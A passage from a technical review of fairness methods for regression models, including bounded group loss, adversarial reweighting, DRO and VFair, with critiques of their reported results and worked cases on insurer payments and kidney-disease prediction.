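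A more basic problem is that minimax depends on a group's total loss, including the noise that no regressor can remove, so the noisier group can effectively determine the regressor however little it gains. In the earlier example of two groups that share one slope, minimax chooses a slope of 0, with losses of 4 in group A and 3 in group B, while a slope of 0.5 would give 4.5 and 1.5. If the noise in group A were 100 instead of 4, minimax would still choose 0. That choice would reduce group A's loss only from 100.5 to 100, while doubling group B's from 1.5 to 3.

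Minimising the worst excess loss would avoid this. In the example, the slope would be 0.5, and each group's excess would be 0.5. But the developer would need to know each group's noise, which is very hard to estimate.

### Capping each group's loss

Bounded group loss lets the developer accept a higher loss for the worst-off group than the minimum possible. In the table of constants, raising the cap from the minimax value of 400 to 410 lowers the overall MSE from 300 to 278, which recovers most of the accuracy lost under minimax.

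Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm for bounded group loss needs only a training method that accepts weights. It doesn't need the grid of thresholds they use for demographic parity, because the objective and the constraints are both average losses.

1. Choose a cap ζ_a for each group and a limit B on the total extra weight. Set a score θ_a to zero for every group.
2. Convert the scores into extra weights, λ_a = B · exp(θ_a) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_b)), where the sum runs over all groups.
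3. Fit a regressor by ordinary training, giving each person in group a the weight 1/n + λ_a/n_a. Here n is the total number of records and n_a is the number in group a.
4. Measure each group's loss, and add η · (loss − ζ_a) to its score. The score rises while the group exceeds its cap and falls while the group is below it.
5. Mix all the regressors so far in equal proportions. Return to step 2 unless changing the regressor or the weights could improve the result only negligibly.
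6. Return the mixture if every group meets its cap, within a small tolerance. Otherwise, report that the caps are impossible to meet.

With constant predictions and a cap of 410, the first fit is 55 and group B's loss is 425. The algorithm then raises group B's weight relative to group A's until each member of group B counts about 2.2 times as much as each member of group A, which gives a prediction of 56.8. A cap of 390 is impossible because the variance in group B is 400, so the algorithm would return no regressor. Agarwal and colleagues consider such a failure useful because the developer then knows to collect more data on that group or find more informative features.

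Caps avoid the levelling-down objection because no group has to get worse merely to match another. For classifiers, Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise recommend setting minimum rates, such as the share of cancers that must be detected in each group.

Someone still has to choose the caps. A single cap can be trivial for one group to meet and impossible for a noisier one. Separate caps solve this, but then the developer has to justify a higher loss for one group. Caps also allow any gap between group losses that are below them, so a regressor with group MSEs of 0.01 and 0.19 passes if the cap is 0.2. Diana and colleagues suggest trying a range of caps, from the minimax value up to the worst-group loss under ordinary training, and plotting the overall loss at each to show the trade-off.

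Small groups also get weaker guarantees. In Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, the amount by which a group's true loss may exceed its cap shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n_a, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000.

Agarwal and colleagues tested only demographic parity, so the experimental evidence on caps comes from others, such as Chi and colleagues, who used bounded group loss as a baseline. On the crime data, lowering the cap from 0.03 to 0.02 reduced the gap in MSE from 0.024 to 0.019, but the share of variance the model explained fell from 54 to 39 percent. A cap of 0.01 gave the same results as 0.02, probably because the models could meet neither cap. On a medical insurance dataset, caps between 0.01 and 0.1 all left the gap at 0.014.

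### Removing group information with an adversary

Chi and colleagues designed two methods to equalise group losses directly, without needing group membership at prediction time. Both target separation and train an additional neural network to detect departures from it.

In the first method, CENet, one network turns a person's features X into a representation Z, and a second network predicts the outcome Y from Z. A third network, the adversary, receives Z together with the true outcome and predicts the person's group. The first two networks minimise

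MSE − λ · (the adversary's loss)

while the adversary minimises its own loss. A larger λ puts more emphasis on removing group information. The adversary sees the true outcome because the outcome may itself reveal something about group. The penalty then covers only the extra group information in Z. Chi and colleagues prove that, when the adversary can do no better than it could from the outcome alone, Z is independent of group among people with the same outcome. Any prediction based on Z then satisfies separation, though the groups' losses can still differ if their outcomes do.

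The second method, WassersteinNet, replaces the adversary's prediction with a score for each pair (Z, Y). The score may change only gradually as Z and Y change, and the penalty is the difference between the groups' average scores. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' joint distributions of Z and Y.

Chi and colleagues claim that minimising this distance also leads to separation. This is true if outcomes have the same distribution in both groups, but can fail otherwise. Suppose a feature has the same distribution in both groups, while outcomes equal the feature in one group and the feature plus 0.5 in the other. Using the feature as Z minimises the distance, but people with the same outcome then have different values of Z depending on their group. A constant Z also attains the minimum, whereas the perfect representation, Z = Y, satisfies separation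 but has twice the minimum distance. The penalty therefore favours a useless representation over a perfect one, and only the MSE term counteracts this preference.

Their 2021 experiments compared both methods against bounded group loss and against a limit on how strongly predictions are related to group. They averaged results over ten random seeds on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Communities and Crime, Law School and medical insurance. Their methods had the best combinations of accuracy and a small loss gap on every dataset except Law School, where the gap shrank only with a large drop in accuracy.

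WassersteinNet was the more reliable of the two, despite the problem with its theory. Increasing λ in CENet sometimes failed to reduce the gap on Adult, crime and insurance, and could noticeably reduce accuracy on Adult and crime. Chi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, a known problem with adversarial networks.

Some of this evidence is weak. Adult and COMPAS have outcomes of 0 or 1, where a uniform regressor also equalises losses, so a small gap there means little without accuracy figures, which Chi and colleagues do report. The insurance data are simulated, and the researchers deliberately kept only 33 men and 331 women. With 30 percent of the records held out, the test data contained about ten men, far too few to measure their loss reliably. For the baseline that limits the relation between predictions and group, the paper's results for crime and Law School are almost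 identical, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Predicting group as a second task

A network can also learn to predict group information rather than hide it. In *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Fairness in Machine Learning Regression* (2025), Pires, Leduino and Berton trained a network with one output for the outcome and another for the sensitive attribute, minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. This objective does not include the gap between groups, but they trained models with 50 different weights and selected those with the best combinations of overall error and gap.

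The two datasets gave very different results. One contains 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, and the task was to predict the severity of their motor symptoms. The fairest model reduced the gap in root mean squared error between men and women from 0.39 to 0.02 and the overall error from 3.33 to 2.88, so both groups gained. The size of the reduction in the gap is uncertain, because the smallest of 50 gaps is probably partly due to luck and only 14 of the patients were women.

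The other dataset contains house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, which they split at the median of a variable based on the share of Black residents. The gap fell from 13.8 to 5.9, or 57 percent, although the text says 68. The overall error rose from 11.5 to 26.0. (The paper calls these root mean squared errors, but they are consistent with its mean absolute error of 2.1 only if they are MSEs.)

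Since each group is half of the test data, we can work out the two MSEs. They were about 18.3 and 4.6 before, and about 29.0 and 23.1 afterwards. Even the better-served half ended up with a higher loss than the worse-served half had at the start. This is a clear case of levelling down, and it can't be seen from the gap or the percentage reduction.

### Parity and equal added loss together

A regressor can also satisfy demographic parity and divide the resulting loss equally between the groups. In *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) constructed one that does both without taking the sensitive attribute as input. It isn't obvious that a non-constant regressor can do this, because if the features are independent and normally distributed, with twice the variance in one group, the only linear regressor that satisfies parity without the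 attribute is a constant.

Their regressor adjusts the best ordinary prediction from the features alone, f\*(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in the north, and everyone else lives in the south. In both groups, ordinary salary predictions, in thousands of dollars, are spread evenly from 40 to 60 in the north and from 60 to 80 in the south.

Each group has at least 20 percent of its members in each region, and these members affect both groups' distributions of predictions equally, so they cancel out. The remaining 60 percent of group A is in the north, and the remaining 60 percent of group B is in the south. Parity holds only if these two remainders have the same distribution of predictions.

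The second step applies the barycentre formula to the surpluses, with equal weights. A person's new prediction is the average of the two surpluses' predictions at the same rank. This raises every prediction in the north by 10 and lowers every prediction in the south by 10. Predictions in both regions are now spread evenly from 50 to 70, so parity holds.

The average squared change is 100 in both groups, even if one group is much larger than the other. In general, the two surpluses are the same share of their groups, and each moves halfway towards the other. The remaining members of the two groups have the same features, so they get the same changes. By contrast, the barycentre regressor that uses group membership gives the minority the larger average change.

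But this criterion equalises only the groups' squared distances from f\*, not their actual losses. The ordinary regressor f\* satisfies it even if it predicts one group's outcomes far worse, because its distance from itself is zero in both groups. The criterion divides the loss added by parity fairly but does not address any disparity that already existed.

Chzhen and Schreuder advise against using their regressor for real decisions. To achieve parity without the sensitive attribute, it infers group from the features and treats people as members of the group they resemble. In the example, the 20 percent of group A who live in the south see their predictions fall by 10, even though group A has the lower predictions on average and parity is supposed to help it. The correction may therefore leave a disadvantaged person who resembles the majority worse off. Chzhen and Schreuder's remedy is to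 let the regressor use the sensitive attribute.

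## Fair regressors when group membership is unknown

Methods that equalise or cap group losses usually need each person's group label during training, which developers often do not have. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex except to test compliance with fair lending rules. Companies that run speech recognisers rarely collect such data, and may not know which groups to protect.

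Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee accurate predictions for every group. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that any classifier that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on some possible group, because a group could consist of exactly the people it misclassifies. Likewise, a group could consist of the people for whom a regressor has the highest losses. Researchers therefore assume either that groups have a minimum size or that the available features reveal something about them.

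### Giving more weight to high losses

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the developer assumes that every group makes up at least a share α of the population. Suppose 80 of 100 people have a loss of 0.1 and the other 20 have a loss of 0.5. If α is 0.1, every group has at least 10 members, so no group's average loss can exceed the average of the 10 highest losses, which is 0.5. Reducing that average lowers the upper limit on every group's average loss, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group to do this.

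Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version of this ceiling. They give people the weights that make the average loss as high as possible, subject to a limit on how unequal the weights may be. The limit applies to the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference between each person's weight and the normal weight of 1. They set it to (1/α − 1)² and minimise the resulting worst-case loss, which equals the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of

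C · √(average of [max(loss − η, 0)]²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1).

When the threshold η is set to its best value, people with losses below η do not affect training, and people with losses far above η affect it most. In one example, 90 percent of people have an outcome of about −1 and 10 percent have an outcome of about 1. Predicting −1 for everyone minimises the mean absolute error but gives the minority an error of about 2. Predicting 0 gives both groups an error of about 1, and DRO's prediction is close to 0.

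The limit is much looser than necessary. Putting all the weight on a group with share α gives its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else a weight of 0. The divergence is then α(1/α − 1)² + (1 − α), which simplifies to 1/α − 1. For a group of 10 percent, the divergence is 9, but the formula sets the limit at 81. DRO therefore guards against weightings that no group of the assumed size could produce, and it may concentrate on a few people with very high losses.

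The people given more weight may have unpredictable or wrongly recorded outcomes, in which case the extra weight helps nobody. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noise weakens their guarantee. They also call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not match the demographic groups known to suffer from bias.

Their own concern was that badly served users leave, so the next model has even less data about them. They tested DRO on an autocomplete system with feedback from 1,000 people who typed tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. In a simulation based on this feedback, DRO raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English group.

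A developer also has to know α. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating it with a survey that protects privacy. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second flip determines the answer. If a share β of people answer "female", the estimated share of women is 2β − 1/2, so if 40 percent answer "female", the estimate is 30 percent. This method works less well for small groups. With 1,000 answers, the estimate for a group of 1 percent has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

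Li and colleagues also object to choosing weights by loss alone, because a person can have a high loss that no small change to the model would reduce. They instead give more weight to a person if a training step on that person's data would also lower the highest losses.

### Giving more weight to recognisable groups

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) does not require a minimum group size. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, to find kinds of people for whom the main model has high losses. The adversary sees each person's features x and outcome y and returns a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. Person i then gets the weight

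1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / [f(x₁, y₁) + … + f(xₙ, yₙ)],

where n is the number of people. The adversary tries to raise the weighted loss, while the main model tries to lower it.

Because the adversary has to use a general rule, it cannot easily pick out isolated errors. For example, it can give more weight to high earners in a certain occupation, but not to 50 unrelated people with wrongly recorded outcomes. A more flexible adversary can find smaller groups but is more likely to fit such errors. Lahoti and colleagues used a linear adversary.

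ARL was tested on three yes/no tasks, with utility measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the Adult income data, ARL raised overall AUC and raised the lowest AUC in any group from 0.867 with ordinary training to 0.881. The lowest group AUC also rose on Law School, from 0.790 to 0.798, but fell on COMPAS, from 0.674 to 0.658. DRO did much worse on COMPAS, at 0.572.

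Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to noisy outcomes and to features that reveal too little about race. A linear model could predict race with 61 percent accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90 percent on Adult and 94 percent on Law School. These figures are hard to compare because they depend on group sizes. In the version of the Law School data that Khani and Liang used, always guessing the larger racial group would be right 86 percent of the time. The organisers of NeurIPS 2020, the machine learning conference that accepted Lahoti and colleagues' paper, considered a clear explanation of the COMPAS result critically important.

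Wrong labels harm both DRO and ARL. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels in the Adult data at random, the two methods performed about equally well until more than 20 percent of the labels were wrong. Above 20 percent, which was the minimum group size they had set for DRO, DRO deteriorated sharply. Errors concentrated in one group could be even harder to handle, because the adversary could identify that group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) calls such errors an overlooked challenge and introduces a test in which up to 60 percent of the labels in minority groups are wrong.

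### Making everyone's loss alike

If everyone has the same loss, every possible group has the same average loss. Wang and colleagues based their method, VFair, on this observation. It tries to reduce the spread of individual losses without raising their average:

minimise the standard deviation of losses, subject to average loss ≤ δ.

Setting δ to the lowest achievable average allows no loss of overall accuracy. This goal is called "harmless Rawlsian fairness", after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes a difference that makes the name a little misleading: Rawlsian fairness aims to maximise the worst-off group's outcome, while minimising variance aims for equality.

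Wang and colleagues prove that the largest gap between groups is at most a constant times the standard deviation. The constant in their proof grows roughly with the square of the number of training records and is about 700,000 for 1,000 records, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. For two groups, the bound based on VAR, the variance of individual losses, is much tighter. To derive it, let the groups have shares p and 1 − p, and let d be the gap between their average losses. The first group's average is (1 − p)d away from the overall average, and the second group's is pd away. The variance between groups is therefore

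p · (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) · p²d² = p(1 − p)d².

This cannot exceed VAR, so

d ≤ standard deviation / √(p(1 − p)).

With two groups, the gap can be at most 2 standard deviations if they are the same size, 3.3 if one group has a share of 10 percent, and about 10 if one has a share of 1 percent. With more than two groups, the gap between groups with shares p and q is at most √(1/p + 1/q) standard deviations. On Law School, VFair reduced the standard deviation from 0.221 to 0.191, which lowers the bound for a group of 1 percent only from 2.2 to 1.9. Both values are too high to guarantee anything.

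DRO also penalises spread. *DuetMoE* (2026), which applies robust training within groups of medical images, proves that for a small enough limit, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. DRO can therefore raise the average loss if this reduces the spread enough, whereas VFair is designed to keep the average at its minimum.

VFair enforces this during training. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises it fastest, and training moves the opposite way. VFair uses the combined gradient

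λ · (gradient of average loss) + (gradient of standard deviation),

which amounts to giving each person the weight

λ + (loss − average loss) / standard deviation.

With losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.173. If λ is 3, the weights are 2.4 for the first three people and 4.7 for the fourth. VFair recalculates λ at every step as the larger of two numbers:

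- 1 − (g · h) / |g|², where g is the gradient of the average loss, h is the gradient of the standard deviation and g · h is their dot product.
- average loss / standard deviation.

The first number keeps the step from raising the average loss. Suppose g is (1, 0) and h is (−2, 1), so reducing the spread alone would raise the average. Then λ is 3 and the combined gradient is (1, 1), which is g plus (0, 1), the part of h that doesn't affect the average. This protection is exact only for very small steps.

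The second number keeps weights from becoming negative, so training never deliberately worsens anyone's prediction, as it can under equal group loss. But the average loss can still rise. When λ equals this number, each person's weight is their loss divided by the standard deviation, so training moves towards minimising the average of the squared losses. With squared error as the loss, that is the average fourth power of the residuals. Suppose 90 percent of students with the same features pass. The best prediction is 0.9 under squared error but 0.675 under the fourth power, which raises the MSE from 0.09 to 0.141.

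Wang and colleagues tested each number alone. With only the first, the MSE on COMPAS was 0.248, close to that of a uniform regressor. With only the second, the MSE on Law School was 0.174, compared with 0.130 for the full method. The full method avoided both problems but took about twice as long to train as ERM.

### The results

The table gives averages over ten runs. There are two groups in AgeDB and 16 in Communities and Crime. The other datasets are divided by sex and race.

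| Dataset | Method | MSE | Worst-group MSE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | ERM | 0.129 | 0.198 | 0.073 |
| Law School | DRO | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Law School | VFair | 0.130 | 0.191 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS | ERM | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.025 |
| COMPAS | DRO | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | VFair | 0.232 | 0.238 | 0.009 |
| Adult | ERM | 0.114 | 0.143 | 0.108 |
| Adult | DRO | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.021 |
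| Adult | VFair | 0.115 | 0.142 | 0.099 |
| Communities and Crime | ERM | 0.412 | 1.097 | 1.066 |
| Communities and Crime | DRO | 0.993 | 2.575 | 2.486 |
| Communities and Crime | VFair | 0.412 | 1.064 | 1.045 |
| AgeDB | ERM | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.0015 |
| AgeDB | DRO | 0.177 | 0.180 | 0.0050 |
| AgeDB | VFair | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.0012 |

ARL gave almost the same gap as ERM on Law School and a slightly larger one on the other four datasets.

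VFair never raised the overall MSE by more than about 0.001, but it made predictions worse for the best-served group on COMPAS and Adult. That group's MSE (the worst-group MSE minus the largest gap) stayed at about 0.124 on Law School, so nearly all of the narrowing there came from better predictions for the worst-served group. On COMPAS it rose from 0.220 to 0.229, slightly more than the worst-served group's MSE fell. On Adult it rose from 0.035 to 0.043 while the worst-served group's MSE fell by only 0.001, so the gap narrowed mostly through levelling down.

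Wang and colleagues conclude that harmless gains are achievable in regression but usually not in classification. When they measured utility by accuracy, the largest gap fell from 12.1 to 11.0 percentage points on Law School and from 16.1 to 15.7 on Adult. Neither change was statistically significant, even though individual losses became much more alike. They explain that accuracy, unlike loss, changes only when a prediction crosses the cutoff. At a given overall accuracy, the number of mistakes is fixed, so the gap can narrow only by changing who is misclassified. The one clear exception was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the gap fell from 3.6 to 2.7 points and overall accuracy rose slightly.

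The explanation is correct, but it limits the value of the regression results. Law School, COMPAS and Adult have yes/no outcomes, so their "regression" versions are the same prediction tasks scored with squared error. If a court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, narrowing the loss gap without moving anyone across the cutoff changes nothing for defendants. Such a change matters only if someone uses the probability itself, for example to set an interest rate.

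When outcomes are yes/no, a regressor can also equalise losses by predicting the same value for everyone, which is how DRO almost closed the gap on Law School and COMPAS. No single prediction can do this on Communities and Crime, where DRO more than doubled both the MSE and the gap. One likely reason is that some of the 16 groups are tiny. If DRO assumes a minimum group size of 0.5 percent, C is about 281, and a handful of communities can dominate training.

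The two datasets with truly numerical outcomes are therefore the best test of VFair, and on both, its effect on group gaps is too small to distinguish from chance. On Communities and Crime, the gap fell by 0.020, while ERM's gap had a standard deviation of 0.057 across runs. On AgeDB, it fell by 0.0003, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. VFair clearly reduced the variance of individual losses, by 23 percent on the crime data and 60 percent on AgeDB, but the evidence that it narrows gaps between demographic groups comes almost entirely from datasets with yes/no outcomes.

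### Where harmless gains could come from

With unlimited data and a flexible enough family of models, only one regressor has the lowest MSE. If two different regressors f and g both had this MSE, averaging their predictions would lower it by a quarter of the average of (f − g)². A zero-tolerance version of VFair could then choose only the regressor that ERM finds. Any improvement over ERM requires departing from these ideal conditions.

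Accepting a slightly higher overall MSE can leave some room to narrow the gap between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have the same features, and the best regressor that does not use group membership predicts 0.1 too low for group A and 0.1 too high for group B. Raising every prediction by 0.05 lowers group A's MSE by 0.0075 and raises group B's by 0.0125. The gap changes by 0.02, but the overall MSE rises by only 0.0025. If group A had the higher loss, this would look almost harmless, although the predictions for group B get worse. On Law School, VFair's gap fell by 0.0070 and its MSE rose by 0.0007, a similar tradeoff.

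This works only if the features do not fully reveal group membership. If they do, the best regressor already gives each group its lowest possible loss, so changing any prediction can only raise group losses.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied the effect of such a tolerance on yes/no decisions. They considered all classifiers whose accuracy is within a fixed margin of the best possible. Searching this set for the fairest classifier gave much fairer results than picking one at random. But with enough data and a small margin, the average classifier in the set falls short of the best possible accuracy by the whole margin. A company that accepts a loss of up to 1 percentage point in accuracy should therefore expect to lose the full point.

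Another possibility is that ERM did not find the best regressor. Suppose a model can tell which of two outcomes, 0 or 1, is more likely, and the more likely outcome occurs two thirds of the time. If the model predicts 0.5 + m when 1 is more likely and 0.5 − m when 0 is more likely, its MSE is 0.25 − m/3 + m². The table shows three choices of m.

| Distance from 0.5 (m) | MSE | Variance of losses |
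|---|---|---|
| 0.070 (too cautious) | 0.232 | 0.004 |
| 0.167 (best) | 0.222 | 0.025 |
| 0.263 (too confident) | 0.232 | 0.062 |

Going from the too confident model to the too cautious one makes losses much more alike without changing the MSE, but the best model has a lower MSE than either. VFair's results on COMPAS, an MSE of 0.232 and a variance of 0.005, are close to the first row, which suggests that VFair mainly moved predictions towards 0.5. The predictions in that row are also poorly calibrated, since the model gives a 57 percent chance to something that happens 67 percent of the time. The AgeDB results are clearer evidence of a weak baseline, because VFair had a lower MSE than ERM, even though ERM minimises only the MSE.

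The comparison also depends on when training stops. Wang and colleagues stopped each method when its training loss was closest to that of a fully trained ERM model. This is a sensible way to compare methods at similar accuracy, but it partly selects for harmlessness. A developer who wants the same result has to train an ERM model first.

A model with more parameters than training records can usually fit those records in many ways. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that reweighting does not let a method such as VFair choose the fairest one. In a linear model with squared error, each training step adds some multiple of each person's features to the coefficients, and the weights affect only the size of the multiples. If nobody's features are a combination of other people's, only one set of coefficients reachable in this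 way fits every record exactly, so ERM and any reweighting method that brings the training error to zero end up with the same coefficients.

They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks if the weights settle at positive values. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, makes a difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. VFair is a form of reweighting, so the linear result applies to it too. Its gains must then come from early stopping, regularisation or a model too small to fit every record.

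Other methods have more room to improve on ERM when there is less data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows that estimation error in linear regression moves both groups' losses away from their intended values by an amount that depends on the noise and on how much the groups' true coefficients differ. A method that happens to reduce this error can help both groups, but so would more data.

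### Successors and later tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of VFair. Related work is also a reason for caution about its results. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which compared methods on image classification, found that a well-tuned ERM model could match or beat methods designed for fairness, and that none of those methods was best on every dataset. Randomly altering the training images, a technique not designed for fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets.

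*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap in classification by at least 1 percentage point. In 70 percent of them, the gap between combined race and sex groups widened or accuracy in the worst-off combined group fell. The figure was still 55 percent for pairs of ERM models that differed only in their random seed, so much of the apparent harm, and presumably much of the apparent benefit, was due to chance.

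Some later methods define harmlessness group by group, which rules out results like VFair's on Adult. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) train one model to divide people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. Each classifier's error rate on its own group must be no higher than that of a single classifier trained on everyone, or that of any other group's classifier. The definition would carry over to regression if average loss replaced the error rate, but they developed and tested the method only for classification.

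The guarantee covers the groups the method creates, which may not match race or sex. Suppose one such group contains 90 men and 10 women, and both the men and the women have an average loss of 4 under the shared model. A separate model that lowers the men's average loss to 2.6 and raises the women's to 6 reduces the group's average to about 2.9, so it meets the first requirement even though it is worse for the women on average.

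*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) applies to numerical outcomes, but it removes group information from the predictions instead of equalising losses. It estimates hidden groups with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several distributions, and keeps only the part of each feature that group membership does not explain. Suppose two equally large groups have feature means that differ by 2, the feature has variance 1 within each group, and the outcome equals the feature plus noise with variance 1. The feature explains two thirds of the variation in outcomes before the adjustment and one third afterwards. Like Cai and colleagues' method, this one protects only the groups it estimates.

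Knowing the real groups makes it easier to improve fairness without harming any group, and to check that none was harmed. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) trains a separate classifier for each demographic group and uses it only where it improves on the shared one. A separate classifier learns from less data, so it can do worse when groups are similar. In tests on medical images, the method consistently improved fairness without reducing performance for any group. A developer who trains without group labels still needs them for at least some test records, because they cannot tell from a low overall loss and a small spread whether a particular group became worse off.

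## Hard cases: medical spending, transplant predictions and property values

Health insurers' payments, transplant surgeons' decisions and homeowners' tax bills can all depend directly on a predicted number. The fairness criterion that suits each case depends on who loses when that number is too high or too low.

### Paying insurers for their members' costs

When a payment formula underpredicts a group's medical costs, insurers lose money on that group. Zink and Rose tried to correct this for people with mental health and substance use disorders. They took 100,000 people from a database of private insurance claims and predicted each person's 2016 spending from age, sex and 62 categories of diagnosis recorded in 2015. About 14 percent of the sample had one of these disorders. Their care cost $11,520 a year on average, compared with $5,880 for everyone else.

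Zink and Rose compared ordinary least squares with five alternatives:

- The average constraint makes the group's average prediction equal its average cost.
- The weighted average constraint lets a chosen share of the original shortfall remain.
- The covariance constraint limits the covariance between group membership and the residual.
- The residual difference penalty adds λ times the squared gap between the groups' average residuals to the loss.
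- The net compensation penalty adds λ times the group's own average residual, without squaring it.

Net compensation is the average payment minus the average cost, so a negative figure means the insurer is underpaid. R² is the share of the variation in spending that the formula explains.

| Method | R² | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 |
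| Residual difference penalty | 12.8% | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Weighted average constraint | 12.6% | −$411 | +$62 |
| Net compensation penalty | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 |
| Average constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |
| Covariance constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |

The last two methods removed 98 percent of the shortfall. R² fell by half a percentage point, which means the MSE rose by only about 0.6 percent. The covariance constraint was meant to be adjustable, but every setting gave the same result, probably because the printed constraint leaves out a division by the number of people. That would make it 100,000 times too strict.

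The net compensation penalty needs careful tuning. Because it isn't squared, it keeps rewarding higher predictions for the group even after the shortfall is gone. It worked well with λ at 10,000, but at 30,000 the predictions substantially overpaid insurers for the group and R² fell to 9 percent.

The average residual is a suitable measure of the harm here because insurers pool their members, so they can tolerate large individual errors that cancel out, but not a group whose costs exceed the payments for it. Equal MSE would be a poor criterion because it ignores the direction of errors and depends heavily on how much each group's costs vary. Demographic parity would be worse, because if both groups had the overall average prediction of about $6,650, insurers would lose about $4,870 a year per person with a disorder, more than twice the original shortfall.

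A formula can be right on average for a group and still underpay for many of its members. Only 2.6 percent of the sample had a mental health or substance use diagnosis that the payment categories cover, so about four fifths of the group had none. Least squares leaves an average residual of zero among people in any category it includes, at least in the training data, so the original shortfall must have come almost entirely from people whose diagnoses the formula left out. The constrained formula made up much of that shortfall by raising payments for the diagnoses it did include, and the coefficient for schizophrenia rose by 180 percent. It probably overpays for people with schizophrenia and still underpays for many others in the group, so insurers would still have the same reason to avoid those others.

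Adding a variable for the whole group would fix this more directly. But Zink and Rose warn that such variables may be unavailable or may encourage too much or too little treatment.

The loss of fit may not be as small on other data. Zink and Rose also simulated a population with two overlapping groups and drew samples of 1,000. In the setting where the constraint did the most damage, it cut the first group's underpayment from 52 to 5 but reduced R² from 44 percent to −583 percent, a far worse fit than predicting the average for everyone. The second group went from an underpayment of 4 to an overpayment of 39. In the other settings, the second group was hardly affected.

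Policymakers who rank formulas by R² might reject one that fits even slightly worse. A deeper objection is that recorded spending already reflects restrictions on care. If insurers have made treatment hard to get, a formula that matches past spending will preserve the problem. Bergquist and colleagues (2019), whom Zink and Rose cite, instead moved money towards underpaid groups in the training data, so that the formula would predict a more desirable pattern of spending.

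### Several groups at once

Correcting one group's payments can leave another group underpaid. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, give each group g its own penalty. For numerical outcomes, they measure unfairness by

U_g = average of (prediction − outcome) in a reference group − average of (prediction − outcome) in group g

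and minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ_g · U_g for every group. In the spending example, U would be 293 − (−1,872) = $2,165.

This penalty is also unsquared, so it tends to overshoot in the same way. If the model can shift each group's predictions freely, the best shift raises group g's average prediction to λ_g / (2n_g) above its average outcome, where n_g is the group's size. With a weight of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000, the new formula would overpay insurers by $500 per member even if the original had been exactly right. The measure also assumes that a higher prediction is better for the group. That holds for payments to insurers, but overestimating kidney function could delay treatment.

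Nakamoto and colleagues give formulas for numerical outcomes, but all their experiments concern yes/no outcomes. Some of their simulations measure unfairness by the gap in error rates, and the other experiments use the gap in true positive rates. In their study of real patients, they predicted which of 67,901 high-risk patients with chronic kidney disease would develop kidney failure in 2019, with White patients as the reference group.

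| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate | Gap, Black | Gap, Asian | Gap, Hispanic non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 points | 15 points | 8 points |
| Best overall penalised model | 95% | 39% | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Penalised to reduce the largest gap | 95% | 27% | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |

The second model appears to narrow the gaps with almost no drawback, but the size of the original gaps is unclear. Another table in the paper lists the unpenalised true positive rate as 38 percent for both Black and white patients and 40 percent for Hispanic non-white patients, which would mean no gap for Black or Hispanic non-white patients. Only 104 Asian patients developed kidney failure, so the fall in the Asian gap from 15 to 10 points represents about five people. The third model nearly closes that gap but misses many more cases overall, which is hard to defend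 when early treatment can delay kidney failure.

None of this shows how well the mean-residual penalty works. Zink and Rose's results are better evidence, though outside the simulations they cover only one group at a time.

### Waiting for a better kidney

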